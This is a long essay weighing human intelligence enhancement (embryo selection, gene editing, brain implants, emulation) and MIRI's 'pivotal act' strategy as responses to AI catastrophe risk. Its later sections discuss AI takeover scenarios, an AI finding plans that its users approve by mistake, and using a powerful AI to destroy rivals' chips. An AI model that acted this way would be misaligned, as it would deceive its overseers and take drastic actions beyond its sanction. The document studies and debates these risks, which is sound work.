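"Algernon's law", named after the mouse in a Daniel Keyes story whose enhanced intelligence does not last, is the rule that any change to the brain that evolution could have made but did not would probably have brought no net gain in reproduction. So if intelligence helped our ancestors to leave descendants, a change that raises it must either have a drawback elsewhere or be one that evolution could not have made. This is a good reason to doubt that a pill could make people much cleverer.

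Benson-Tilsen lists several ways around the rule. Some old drawbacks no longer matter much. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, which was dangerous when food was scarce but is trivial when food is plentiful. Evolution also removes slightly harmful mutations slowly, so everyone carries some, and stronger selection could remove more. Engineers can use wires and computers, which were never available to evolution. People may also be willing to give up some fertility for intelligence, a trade that evolution would select against.

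Some evidence suggests that genes for intelligence do little harm within the ordinary range. Among nearly 6,000 American children of European ancestry, those with higher genetic scores for cognitive ability had fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder and psychosis, and no more autistic traits. Nobody has data on people far outside the ordinary range.

### Embryo selection

In embryo selection, a couple produces several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory reads the DNA of each, and the parents implant the one with the highest polygenic score. The score adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. Compared with a random embryo from the same couple, the expected gain is

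gain = *E*(*n*) × *r* × *s*/√2.

Here *E*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.54 for ten embryos. The correlation between the score and the trait is *r*, and *s* is the trait's standard deviation. The formula divides by √2 because siblings have only half as much genetic variance as unrelated people. A score that explains 10% of the variance has *r* = √0.10, or about 0.32. Ten embryos then give 1.54 × 0.32 × 10.6, or about 5 points, against a target of 105.

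The relevant value of *r* is the correlation within families, because parents choose between sibling embryos. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early scores partly picked up genes that were merely common in well-off groups. In the strongest recent study, a commercial score had a within-family correlation of about 0.36 with a short reasoning test taken by 4,642 pairs of British siblings. Correcting for the imprecision of short tests and including results from American siblings brings the correlation to about 0.45, which raises the gain from ten embryos to about 7 points. Outsiders cannot fully check this result because the company keeps its method secret. The score is also weaker for people of other ancestries, and its effect is only 59% as large among East Asian Americans.

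The last column of this table shows the most that selection could achieve if genes explain 70% of the variance in IQ and a score captured all of it:

| Embryos | Score explaining 10% | Best current score | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 points | 4 points | 8 points |
| 10 | 5 points | 7 points | 14 points |
| 100 | 8 points | 12 points | 22 points |
| 1,000 | 11 points | 15 points | 29 points |

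The polygenic scores used to rank embryos have improved quickly. Gwern's *Embryo selection* estimated that selecting from ten embryos with the best score of 2016 would gain about 3 IQ points. But *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* correctly argues that selection on a continuous trait has limited value. Most couples will gain less than the formula suggests for ten embryos, because a typical IVF cycle yields ten to twenty eggs, only a few of which grow into embryos fit to implant, and some of those never lead to a birth. No published study has measured the gain in children whose parents selected them for intelligence.

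Herasight, which sells such scores, sees the number of embryos as the bottleneck, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. But going from ten embryos to a thousand only doubles the gain. One round of selection cannot come near the target, even with a perfectly accurate score.

### Iterated selection

Embryo selection could raise intelligence much further if scientists repeated it over several generations in the laboratory. They would take stem cells from the best embryo, turn them into eggs or sperm, combine these with eggs or sperm from another selected embryo, and select again, without anyone having to be born between rounds. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this idea in 2014. At 7 IQ points a round, a gain of 105 points would take 15 rounds, or more if useful genetic variation ran low.

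A faster version would select among single cells. If scientists could start meiosis, the cell division that halves the chromosomes to make eggs and sperm, in cultured cells, they could pick the best of the resulting cells, fuse two of them and repeat. Benson-Tilsen estimates very roughly that this could raise a genetic score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months for about $100,000. A gain of ten standard deviations in the score would raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points, if the score's correlation with IQ is one third, and by 68 points if it is 0.45. At the higher correlation, the full target of seven standard deviations of IQ would take a gain of about 15.6 standard deviations in the score.

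The calculation is valid only if the score keeps working far beyond the range of anyone who has ever lived. Farm animal breeding offers some support for this. Broiler chickens bred in 2005 grew to more than four times the weight of a 1957 breed on the same feed, well outside the original range. They also developed leg and heart problems, because breeders had selected mainly for growth. Scientists could also select for health in humans, but they would have no adults with similar genomes to learn from.

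The main obstacle is that nobody can yet make healthy human eggs or sperm from stem cells. Several groups have made partial progress:

- Researchers at Oregon Health & Science University made human eggs from skin cells in 2025, but the chromosomes separated at random instead of in matched pairs. In Science News' *Scientists made human egg cells from skin cells*, team member Paula Amato estimates that clinical trials are at least a decade away.
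- The company Conception announced in July 2026 that it had grown immature eggs from reprogrammed blood cells, as Langtree (2026) reports in *Conception Grows First Early Human Eggs From Stem Cells*.
- George Church's laboratory at Harvard got human stem cells to begin meiosis, a first for live human cells outside the body, according to the Wyss Institute's *Recapitulating egg and sperm development in the dish*. The cells got about two-thirds of the way through, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *George Church's lab gets closer to creating human eggs in a dish*.

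To develop normally, a cell needs both the right genes and the right epigenetic marks, the chemical tags that control which genes are active. Benson-Tilsen considers getting these marks right the main bottleneck for all the stronger genetic methods. Even after this problem is solved, children born through these methods will need years to grow up.

### Editing embryos

Gene editing would write chosen variants into an embryo instead of relying on chance. The original CRISPR method cuts both strands of the DNA and leaves the cell to repair the break. Human embryos repair these breaks badly, and earlier experiments left chromosome errors in up to half of the cells. Base editing does less damage because it nicks one strand and converts a single letter of the DNA into another.

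In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (2026), Jerabek, Kim and colleagues used base editing on one-cell embryos to change a gene that affects cholesterol and two genes for fetal haemoglobin. In one experiment, 61% of 77 cells had the intended edit in both copies of the gene, 23% had it in one and 16% in neither. The team found no large deletions and no damage to the targeted chromosomes. About a third of the embryos developed normally for several days when the researchers injected the editor as a protein, but none did when they injected it as RNA. Another team has since used base editing to show that human embryos need a protein called NANOG, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026).

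This is a large technical advance, but two problems remain even for a single gene. Unintended edits elsewhere in the genome still occurred with one of the two guide molecules that Jerabek and colleagues used. In seven of the nine embryos they checked for mosaicism, different cells carried different edits. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a mosaic embryo might pass the test and still carry errors in its other cells. Injecting the editor at fertilisation, before the embryo copies its chromosomes, might reduce mosaicism, but the team had too few embryos to tell.

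Raising intelligence would take far more edits than lowering cholesterol. If each edit added 0.2 points, reaching the target would take 525 edits. In a recent experiment on ordinary body cells, prime editing, another gentler form of CRISPR, caused unintended insertions or deletions in fewer than one in 500 edits. At a rate of one in 500, 525 edits would leave about one error per cell on average. Scientists would also have to know which variants actually affect the brain. A polygenic score can rely on nearby variants that have no effect themselves but are usually inherited with one that does, whereas editing those nearby variants would achieve nothing.

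Scientists could instead edit stem cells in several rounds and discard any with mistakes. This would avoid mosaicism, but they would still face the epigenetic bottleneck when turning an edited cell into a healthy embryo. No one has therefore demonstrated that editing affects human intelligence.

### Companies and the law

Several companies want to edit embryos. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes a meeting of about 100 investors, scientists and others that the Berkeley Genomics Project held in Berkeley in 2025. Bootstrap Bio makes intelligence a key part of its pitch. Preventive, whose investors include Coinbase chief executive Brian Armstrong, says it wants to prevent serious disease. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, one of whom, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. Stein's *This startup wants to prove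 gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin is trying to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes outweigh the risks.

Experts disagree widely about when editing will be ready for use in pregnancies. Max Berry, who co-founded the biotechnology company Nucleostream, told the Berkeley meeting that it could happen within 12 to 24 months with enough money. Amato, who now advises Preventive, said three to five years. Three professional organisations for cell and gene therapy estimated that research into the risks alone would "take much more than a decade". Berry was estimating when someone could attempt it in a country with lax rules, while the organisations were asking when it would be safe.

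Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, and that none expressly permitted them. The best-known violation came in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such editing an explicit crime.

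The US ban is less secure. For about a decade, Congress has added a rider to its annual spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. The ban would lapse if Congress left the rider out. Companies could also go abroad. Undark reports that Bootstrap Bio has considered trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras, and that Preventive has considered the United Arab Emirates.

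The base-editing experiment has intensified the dispute over editing human embryos. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher who was not involved, told Scientific American that "the cat's out of the bag" (*Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*). Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos, supported the research (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, want a moratorium of at least ten years. They argue that few patients need heritable editing, since most couples at risk can screen their embryos instead. That argument is strong for disease, but screening cannot replace editing for someone who wants much higher intelligence.

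Embryo selection faces fewer legal obstacles. American clinics are allowed to offer polygenic scores for intelligence, while British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved.

### Enhancing adults

No method has yet come close to raising a healthy adult's intelligence by a standard deviation. One that did would be the obvious choice, because it would avoid the wait for children to grow up.

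Adult gene editing would deliver a gene editor to the brain cells of a living person. Benson-Tilsen guesses that it could raise intelligence by at most two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, and calls this optimistic. Many of the relevant genes act in childhood, and many cells would never receive the edits. In the nearest success so far, doctors in Philadelphia designed a treatment for a baby with a rare metabolic disorder that rewrote one letter of DNA in his liver cells. The liver is much easier to reach than the brain, and the treatment needed only one edit, while raising intelligence would take hundreds. Delivery can also be dangerous. In 2022 a 27-year-old man died from an immune reaction to the virus that carried his gene therapy.

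Brain-computer interfaces use electrodes to read and stimulate neurons. They have restored some lost abilities. In 2023, one let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly communicate at 62 words a minute. But healthy people speak faster than that, and nobody knows what a computer should calculate to make someone better at philosophy. Benson-Tilsen therefore prefers to connect brain tissue to other brain tissue, either across distant regions of one brain or between two people. Long-range wiring makes up about half of the human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that such connections matter for intelligence. He guesses that a major effect within one brain would take over a million connections. Neuralink's first human implant had 1,024 electrodes, and current electrodes kill more neurons than they record. If each tenfold increase took five years, reaching a million would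 take about fifteen, and researchers would still need to test whether the extra connections helped.

Surgeons could also transplant at least 100 million laboratory-grown neurons into the brain. In a Parkinson's trial reported in 2025, surgeons implanted up to 2.7 million cells on each side of the brain, and some patients' movement improved. Raising intelligence this way would require nearly twenty times as many cells. The new neurons would also have to form useful connections in an adult brain, and misplaced connections could cause seizures.

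All three methods are slow to test, according to Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* (2026). Geneticists can learn from the billions of people already alive, but someone testing an adult treatment may wait a year for a single data point. The volunteer may need even longer to develop new ways of thinking. Practice alone also improves test scores, so a higher score may not mean the treatment worked. Animal tests help little because nobody has a good measure of animal intelligence that carries over to people. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects adult methods to take decades unless a government funds them on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

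### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would involve scanning an experienced researcher's brain in detail and running a copy of it on a computer, which would avoid waiting for a child to grow up. The copy could run faster than the original, and programmers could duplicate it or test changes on it.

Scientists have made progress on the scanning. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A simulation built on that map correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and help start feeding. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped about half a billion connections in a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, after recording the activity of many of the same neurons while the mouse watched videos. Researchers at Harvard and Google needed 1.4 petabytes of data for one cubic millimetre of human brain. A whole human brain is about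 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so it would take roughly 1.7 million petabytes.

Storage may be easier than modeling how the brain works over time. Benson-Tilsen says that scientists partly understand what neurons do within a second but know little about processes that take longer than five seconds, and that thinking depends on these slower processes. A wiring map does not show how connections change as someone learns. An emulation that modeled these changes badly might see and move correctly but be unable to do research.

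He also considers emulation the most dangerous method, because a partial success could give AI developers what they need to build AGI, and small copying errors could produce a mind with distorted values. MIRI views emulation more favourably.

### Years until the first enhanced researchers

Benson-Tilsen labels his own comparison of the methods a "table of made-up numbers". The times below are also rough guesses, except that embryo selection is already available:

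| Method | Time to develop | Further time before anyone does research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | None | 20–25 years | 20–25 years |
| Iterated selection | 10–20 years | 20–25 years | 30–45 years |
| Embryo editing for intelligence | 10–20 years | 20–25 years | 30–45 years |
| Adult gene editing, interfaces or added tissue | 20–40 years | 1–10 years | 21–50 years |
| Whole brain emulation | 30 years or more | Almost none | 30 years or more |

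The fastest method is also one of the weakest, adding about 7 IQ points. The methods that might add 50 points or more would produce their first researchers in the late 2050s at the earliest.

In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen concedes that genetic methods are almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but argues that speeding them up is still worth doing. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, and enhanced researchers would end the danger as soon as they were ready. Having them ready in year 40 instead of year 50 then lowers the total risk by 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 percentage points. At 10% a year, the reduction is about 1 point. However, the chance that AGI arrives before year 40 is 87% at the 5% rate and 99% at the 10% rate, so enhancement would probably come too late unless AGI development were halted for decades.

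## Whether more intelligent people would lower the risk

Suppose a halt lasted long enough for a generation of enhanced children to grow up. They would lower the risk only if they did more to make AI safe than to bring dangerous AI closer.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhanced researchers to know whether they have solved alignment. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they say the problem looks solvable, but people today are not intelligent enough for their confidence in a solution to mean much. Alchemists were similarly confident that they could make gold. Their mistakes did not kill everyone, whereas a mistake about superintelligence might. People a step or two beyond Einstein would still make mistakes, but they might notice when they were rationalising and stop being systematically overconfident.

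How well researchers judge alignment plans could matter a lot if few plans would work. Suppose 1% of plans would work, and researchers approve 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. Only about 8% of the plans they approve would work. To raise that to 90%, they would have to approve no more than about one bad plan in a thousand.

There is some evidence that intelligence improves judgement, such as the study described in PsyPost's *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan*. But people can learn about lifespans from their relatives and from statistics, while nobody has experience of superintelligence. High intelligence also didn't keep Isaac Newton from spending decades on alchemy. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that this is why they want people more intelligent than Newton, but then they are relying on an ability nobody has ever observed.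 They call it "very uncertain" whether enhancement would work out, and present it as the most promising of many options that people should explore.

### Benson-Tilsen's arguments

Benson-Tilsen makes a broader case for human intelligence amplification (HIA) in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025). One of his arguments, based on Bostrom's reversal test, is that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI, and the present level is unlikely to be exactly the safest, so making people more intelligent would probably help. He admits that this is not a real proof.

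Both premises are open to doubt. If nobody had ever had an IQ above 100, people might never have invented computers. Lowering everyone's intelligence now would be different, because the chips already exist and less able people might use them more carelessly. The present level may also be special, because laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are. For example, regulators might not understand what much more intelligent researchers were doing. Benson-Tilsen raises this point in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a collection of arguments against his own position, not all of which he believes. The reversal test fairly challenges anyone who assumes that the present level is best, but it cannot show whether more intelligence would raise or lower the risk.

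His better argument is that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, it is easier to build an AI that kills everyone than one that helps people. AI developers can also work by trial and error, since a failed attempt at AGI does no great harm. Alignment researchers may get only one attempt at a superintelligence, so they have to rely on theory. Extra intelligence should therefore help alignment researchers more than AI developers.

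*Part 2* gives several reasons why an extra thinker might contribute more to AI development than to alignment, even though alignment needs more thought. AI developers have working systems to experiment on, and many people can try different ideas at once. In alignment, a new idea often only rules out some possible solutions, and other researchers must understand it before they can make progress. Alignment work also takes patience and a willingness to look for flaws in one's own ideas, which IQ tests hardly measure. Benson-Tilsen concludes that alignment benefits most from a few extremely intelligent people, while AI development also benefits from many somewhat intelligent ones. This counts against embryo selection, the only method available now, because it would produce many slightly enhanced people.

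Benson-Tilsen also thinks enhancement could weaken the motive to build AGI, because fewer people would want to risk building it to cure diseases if millions of geniuses were already doing so. A critic in *New cause area* (2026), a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that developers build AI because they think they can, and because they expect it to arrive sooner and cost less than enhanced people. Benson-Tilsen concedes in the *FAQ* that the effect is presumably not very large. According to *Part 2*, enhancement could even speed up AI development if developers hurried to finish before enhanced people could replace or stop them.

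### Byrnes's baseline

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, partly playing devil's advocate, starts from a simpler model in which more geniuses would speed up all research, including work on AI capabilities and alignment. The world would then reach the same end sooner, and Byrnes thinks that end is probably disaster.

Suppose AGI needs 20 more years of research at the present pace and alignment needs 60. Suppose also that enhanced researchers double the pace of both, and that a halt cuts AI research to 10% of its present level, the upper end of Scher's guess for a ban:

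| | AGI arrives after | Alignment takes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither enhancement nor a halt | 20 years | 60 years |
| Enhancement only | 10 years | 30 years |
| Halt only | 200 years | 60 years |
| Enhancement and a halt | 100 years | 30 years |

Without a halt to AI development, enhancing human intelligence only brings the disaster forward. With a halt, enhancement halves the time the halt has to last. If the halt has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, shortening it from about 60 years to 30 lowers the chance that it collapses before researchers solve alignment from 45% to 26%. Enhancement can therefore reduce the risk even if it helps alignment and capabilities research equally, as long as something else holds AI development back.

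That advantage disappears if enhancement speeds up AI research much more than alignment. If it sped up AI research tenfold and alignment only twofold, AGI would arrive after 20 years of the halt, ten years too early. Benson-Tilsen gives a reason to worry about this. Inspectors can find large training runs, but the search for new AI ideas needs little hardware, so it is the hardest research to police and also gains the most from intelligence. Enforcement gains less because much of it is legwork and negotiation.

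### Whether intelligent people are more cautious

Byrnes's model would also fail if very intelligent people mostly refused to build AGI. Benson-Tilsen thinks many would refuse, because people who understand a danger well feel it more strongly. For example, someone who knows how HIV spreads recoils from a used needle, even though the virus is invisible. He adds that today's AI researchers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people obviously more able than they are.

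Byrnes considers a version of this idea, in which today's geniuses are clever enough to advance AI but not to see that they shouldn't. He rejects it because intelligence and good decisions about AI seem largely unrelated among the people he observes. He also doubts that a few thousand geniuses would end up in charge, because millions of people are already more intelligent than many political leaders and company executives but do not hold those jobs.

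In the comments on *Part 2*, Wei Dai, who in 2004 suggested intelligence amplification as an alternative to building AI, notes that millions of people have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on AI risk. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost nobody of any IQ does. Suppose 3,000 people work on AI safety, and 300 of them are among five million people in the world with an IQ above 145. Then about one in 17,000 of those five million works on AI safety, compared with one in three million of everyone else. But very intelligent people are probably just as overrepresented among those who build AI, so these numbers don't refute Byrnes's model.

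Benson-Tilsen replied to Dai that humanity lacks people who combine high intelligence with other rare qualities, such as wisdom. Suppose one person in a thousand has enough of those qualities, whatever their IQ. If ability followed the same bell curve everywhere, about 2,300 living people would have an IQ of at least 175, and only two or three of them would also have the other qualities. Another 100,000 people at that level would include about a hundred who had both. The other 99,900 would be equally able but less wise, so the increase would help only if the hundred could do more for safety than the rest did to advance AI.

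Surveys offer little help because they have measured knowledge and education instead of intelligence:

- Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. Those least familiar with ideas from AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe, while the most concerned knew slightly less about machine learning. People who are already worried may simply read more about safety, and only 10% of those invited took part.
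- In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), students who had taken a class on AI were more likely to agree that the risk of extinction deserves serious attention. They had chosen the class, so it may not have changed their minds.
- Travis M., in *Study Report*, a survey of 403 US adults for the website Clearer Thinking, found that neither education nor self-reported knowledge of AI predicted how worried people were. The survey averaged 16 concerns, including scams and low-quality content, so it shows little about fear of extinction.

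*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, are less pessimistic about catastrophes than specialists in those risks. The paper suggests that the specialists are more likely to be wrong, because pessimists may be drawn to the subject and rarely find out whether their forecasts were right. But superforecasters cannot check their forecasts of extinction either. If they are right, the danger that enhancement is meant to address is smaller than pessimists think. If they are wrong, good judgement about ordinary events does not carry over to AI, and enhanced people might have the same weakness.

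### The values of enhanced and emulated people

Enhanced people might also be dangerous themselves. *Part 2* compares raising IQ alone to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. Parents who use a controversial technology might be unusually reckless and raise reckless children. Enhanced people might form a close group whose members make the same mistakes, and the public might trust them too much.

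Yudkowsky and Soares reply that modestly enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, while an AI may have nothing like them. They would start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly, and have them work in a well-designed institution. They accept that a power grab by these people is a reasonable worry, but think it is easier to prevent than an AI takeover. This is plausible, since people have long experience of limiting one another's power. However, nobody can tell which embryos will become altruistic people, so choosing participants for their altruism works best with adults.

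One participant in the *New cause area* debate suggested offering free enhancement only to people who also accepted a moral upgrade, such as greater empathy. Benson-Tilsen is wary of selecting for personality. Scientists cannot yet predict personality well from genes, and an authoritarian government could use the same methods to make children obedient.

Emulated people are a harder case, because one copying error could distort the values of many fast-running copies. Researchers could compare each copy with the original person and run it slowly at first, which should reveal large errors but might miss subtle ones.

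It would also be hard for a halt to keep emulation research from helping AI developers, who could use its findings about how brains learn. The simplest solution is to leave emulation out. Genetic enhancement depends on reproductive medicine and stem cell research, which are of little use for building AI.

### Access, consent and eugenics

If enhancement were affordable only for rich parents, it could turn a gap in wealth into a lasting gap in ability. Benson-Tilsen wants the technology to be cheap and available to everyone, and supports research to make genetic scores work equally well for people of all ancestries. But open access makes it impossible to reserve enhancement for people who would use it carefully. *Part 2* accepts this and assumes that anyone can have enhancement.

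A critic in the debate also feared that if one country adopted enhancement and its neighbour banned it, people in the first would treat those in the second as inferior. Benson-Tilsen answered that enhanced children would vary so much that no clear line would separate them from others. His answer is convincing for small gains, but in the comments on the *FAQ* he says he wants parents to be able to choose an average expected IQ of about 175, which hardly anyone reaches naturally.

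Children also cannot agree to be enhanced. Benson-Tilsen replies that parents already make many choices for children without their consent, and wants clinics and lawmakers to learn from what enhanced people later say about their treatment. Children would bear a heavier burden if they grew up knowing that their parents or government expected them to save the world. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that the AI argument "somewhat instrumentalizes children", and says society should judge the technology mainly by whether it benefits them, for example by preventing disease.

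This answer respects the children but weakens the case for enhancement as a way to reduce AI risk. As Byrnes expects, many may work on AI instead if nobody steers them toward alignment. Governments could reduce the conflict by paying alignment researchers well and letting enhanced adults choose their careers. Enhancing adults instead of children would avoid the problem of consent, if anyone could make it work.

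Many critics see this as a return to eugenics. In the twentieth century, US states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the name of improving the population, and Nazi Germany went from forced sterilisation to mass murder. Benson-Tilsen says his proposal is the opposite, because parents would decide for their own children and no authority would rank traits as good or bad. One critic replied that inventors do not control how a society uses their technology. Benson-Tilsen points out that authoritarian governments could already force parents to select embryos and, as far as he knows, have not done so, but he grants that they would have more reason to if the methods worked better. He suggests treaties against coercion and would oppose any work on a genetic score for obedience.

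### If AGI is only a few years away

The *FAQ* offers several answers to the objection that AGI will arrive before enhanced children grow up. One is that people should be less confident that AGI is close. Benson-Tilsen thinks current models mostly reproduce skills that people have demonstrated, and are still far worse than people at learning efficiently and forming new concepts. A commenter replied that models have since discovered new theorems. This answer doesn't help someone who has concluded that AGI is a few years away.

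His argument about the value of speed also fails without a halt. If there is a 50% chance of AGI within three years and the same yearly risk continues after that, having enhanced researchers ready in year 40 instead of year 50 would reduce the total risk by less than 0.01 percentage points. If there is also a 20% chance that governments start a halt, which then has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, having the researchers ready ten years earlier would reduce the risk by about 1.3 percentage points, assuming they would end the danger as soon as they were ready.

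His question about what a pause is for is still a good one, however soon AGI would otherwise arrive, because a halt that people do not use to find a lasting solution only postpones the danger. Benson-Tilsen argues that if enhancement is the only way out, having it ready a year earlier is worth as much as making the halt last a year longer. He also says very few people work on it, so an extra researcher or donor could make an unusually large difference. Both points justify some work on enhancement before a halt begins, because the children will take just as long to grow up whenever that work starts.

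Yudkowsky and Soares agree that enhancing human intelligence cannot win a race against AI companies. They write that it is "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032", and that enhanced researchers might need years or decades to solve alignment. They would shut down the companies first, and are willing to work with people who want a shutdown but oppose enhancement.

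## Using a limited AI to stop all other projects

Yudkowsky and Soares now want governments to shut down the AI companies, but for years MIRI's leaders put more hope in a plan that did not depend on governments. Under that plan, one careful project would build a limited AI and use it to stop anyone else from building a lethal one. This is the best-known kind of pivotal act.

The term "pivotal act" comes from Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas about alignment. The site's page *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that will "make a large positive difference a billion years later". Examples include raising human intelligence far beyond its present range, running copies of researchers' brains at 10,000 times normal speed (about 27 years of thinking per day), and preventing all hostile superintelligences.

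The definition is strict because researchers might otherwise call any useful work pivotal. Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck with a few aces, which stand for superintelligences, red for good outcomes and black for catastrophes. A card that raised the share of red aces left in the deck from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, but one that slowed the dealing by 1% or raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would not. By this standard, neither curing cancer nor proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, is pivotal.

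### Aligning an AI for one task

The argument for using a limited AI to stop other projects is based on how quickly other developers would catch up with the leader. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that two years after the leading developer gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. If the leader builds only a weak, safe AI, or nothing at all, one of the others will eventually build something dangerous, so the leader has to use its AI to stop them.

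A superintelligence that ran the world for people's benefit would also end the danger, but its developers would have to get all its values right. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an alternative, an AI that only follows orders of limited scope. It could check with its users when an order was unclear, and would need only enough power for the task. Its developers would also have less to specify. Explaining "cure cancer" to an AI so that it does not kill patients or cause other harm is hard, but probably easier than explaining everything people value. According to Arbital, this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

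Developers would still have to choose the task. Arbital's *Minimality principle* recommends the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if the plan's physical actions look riskier. For example, persuading every government to stop AI development would require an AI that is extremely good at influencing people, and it could use that skill on its own developers. Building machines that disable chips sounds much worse, but it might require detailed knowledge of materials and very little knowledge of human minds.

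The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that such limits would make an AI much safer. In the comments on *Task-directed AGI*, he argued that an AI that needs human instructions for every major decision would fall far behind one that predicts what its users would say. He expected wrong predictions to cause mostly harmless mistakes, because even a rough model of people is enough to predict that they would not order their own deaths. Yudkowsky replied that an AI searching for plans its users would approve might find a plan that would kill them but that they would approve by mistake. He thought it more likely than not that an AI trusted with all human values would be much harder to build than a limited one. If Christiano is right that the limits would put an AI far behind, a project would need a long lead to use them.

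### The example of destroying the world's chips

Yudkowsky's stock example is an AI that builds tiny machines to destroy every GPU, the chips that developers use to train AI. He does not propose doing this. The machines would have to find chips all over the world, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He also expects every real pivotal act to be politically unacceptable, so he chose one that he could disown. He uses the example to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take, and he calls it a mild overestimate.

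Yudkowsky also tests alignment proposals by asking whether they would work on an AI that could shut down all the GPUs. Many proposals fail because the AI they describe is too weak to do that, or because the method would not align an AI strong enough to do it.

Destroying the chips would not be enough by itself because, as Wei Dai points out, everyone would start building new ones the next day. Whoever destroyed them would also have to keep the chip factories closed or monitored permanently.

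### How MIRI tried the idea and dropped it

When Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000, they wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. MIRI says they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Its new goal was "friendly AI", an autonomous superintelligence with humane values. In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky said that somebody had to build one and that "'Someone' is us". In 2013 MIRI softened its mission statement, saying it would build such an AI only "as necessary".

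By about 2016 the goal had become a limited AI. A later account on LessWrong attributes the change to deep learning, which suggested that developers could reach AGI without much insight into how intelligence works. Developers would then have too little time to align a superintelligence well enough to trust it with the world.

MIRI (2017) explained the new strategy by reasoning backward from a good future:

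1. People need a long, stable period to work out what future they want.
2. Before that, someone must end the period in which AGI could cause a catastrophe.
3. This will take new technology, and the likeliest way to get it soon enough is an AGI that carries out a few science and engineering tasks.
4. That AGI should have only the abilities it needs for those tasks.
5. Its developers need a large lead, strong security, trustworthy leaders, and a good understanding of what every part of the system is doing.

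MIRI presented this plan as the most likely way for things to go well, and said that no existing project met all the conditions developers would have to meet. No company meets them now, because nobody can explain what every part of a modern model is doing. MIRI also expected that most kinds of AGI would take years to align once developers had built them. America's estimated lead over China, about six months, would be too short for that.

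From 2017, MIRI's researchers looked for a way to build AI that people could understand and align, without relying on the usual automated adjustment of weights. They kept most of their results secret. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". It was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. Soares did not know whether to blame the theory, the execution, or the difficulty of the subject. MIRI's leaders had no plan to replace the project, and were just as pessimistic about most other groups' proposals. A MIRI employee commenting on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 was "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing.

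MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities in 2023, after its leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. They had also become more hopeful about politicians and the public, who took warnings about extinction more seriously after the release of ChatGPT than MIRI had expected. MIRI still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan looked worse.

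This history shows that one small group could not find a safe way to build AI in about three years, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody can. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update estimated that only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. MIRI also never got far enough to test whether a limited AI could carry out a pivotal act.

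### Critch's objection

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argues that a lab's plan to shut down other projects by force does harm even if nobody carries it out. Other labs would hear of the plan from departing staff, fear an attack, and race to build AGI first. The lab with the plan would have to hire people willing to sabotage competitors, and they might not trust one another. Once they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before rivals could defend themselves.

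The problem gets worse if several labs have the same plan, because the least careful one may act first. If ten labs each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that their AI is safe enough, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 65%.

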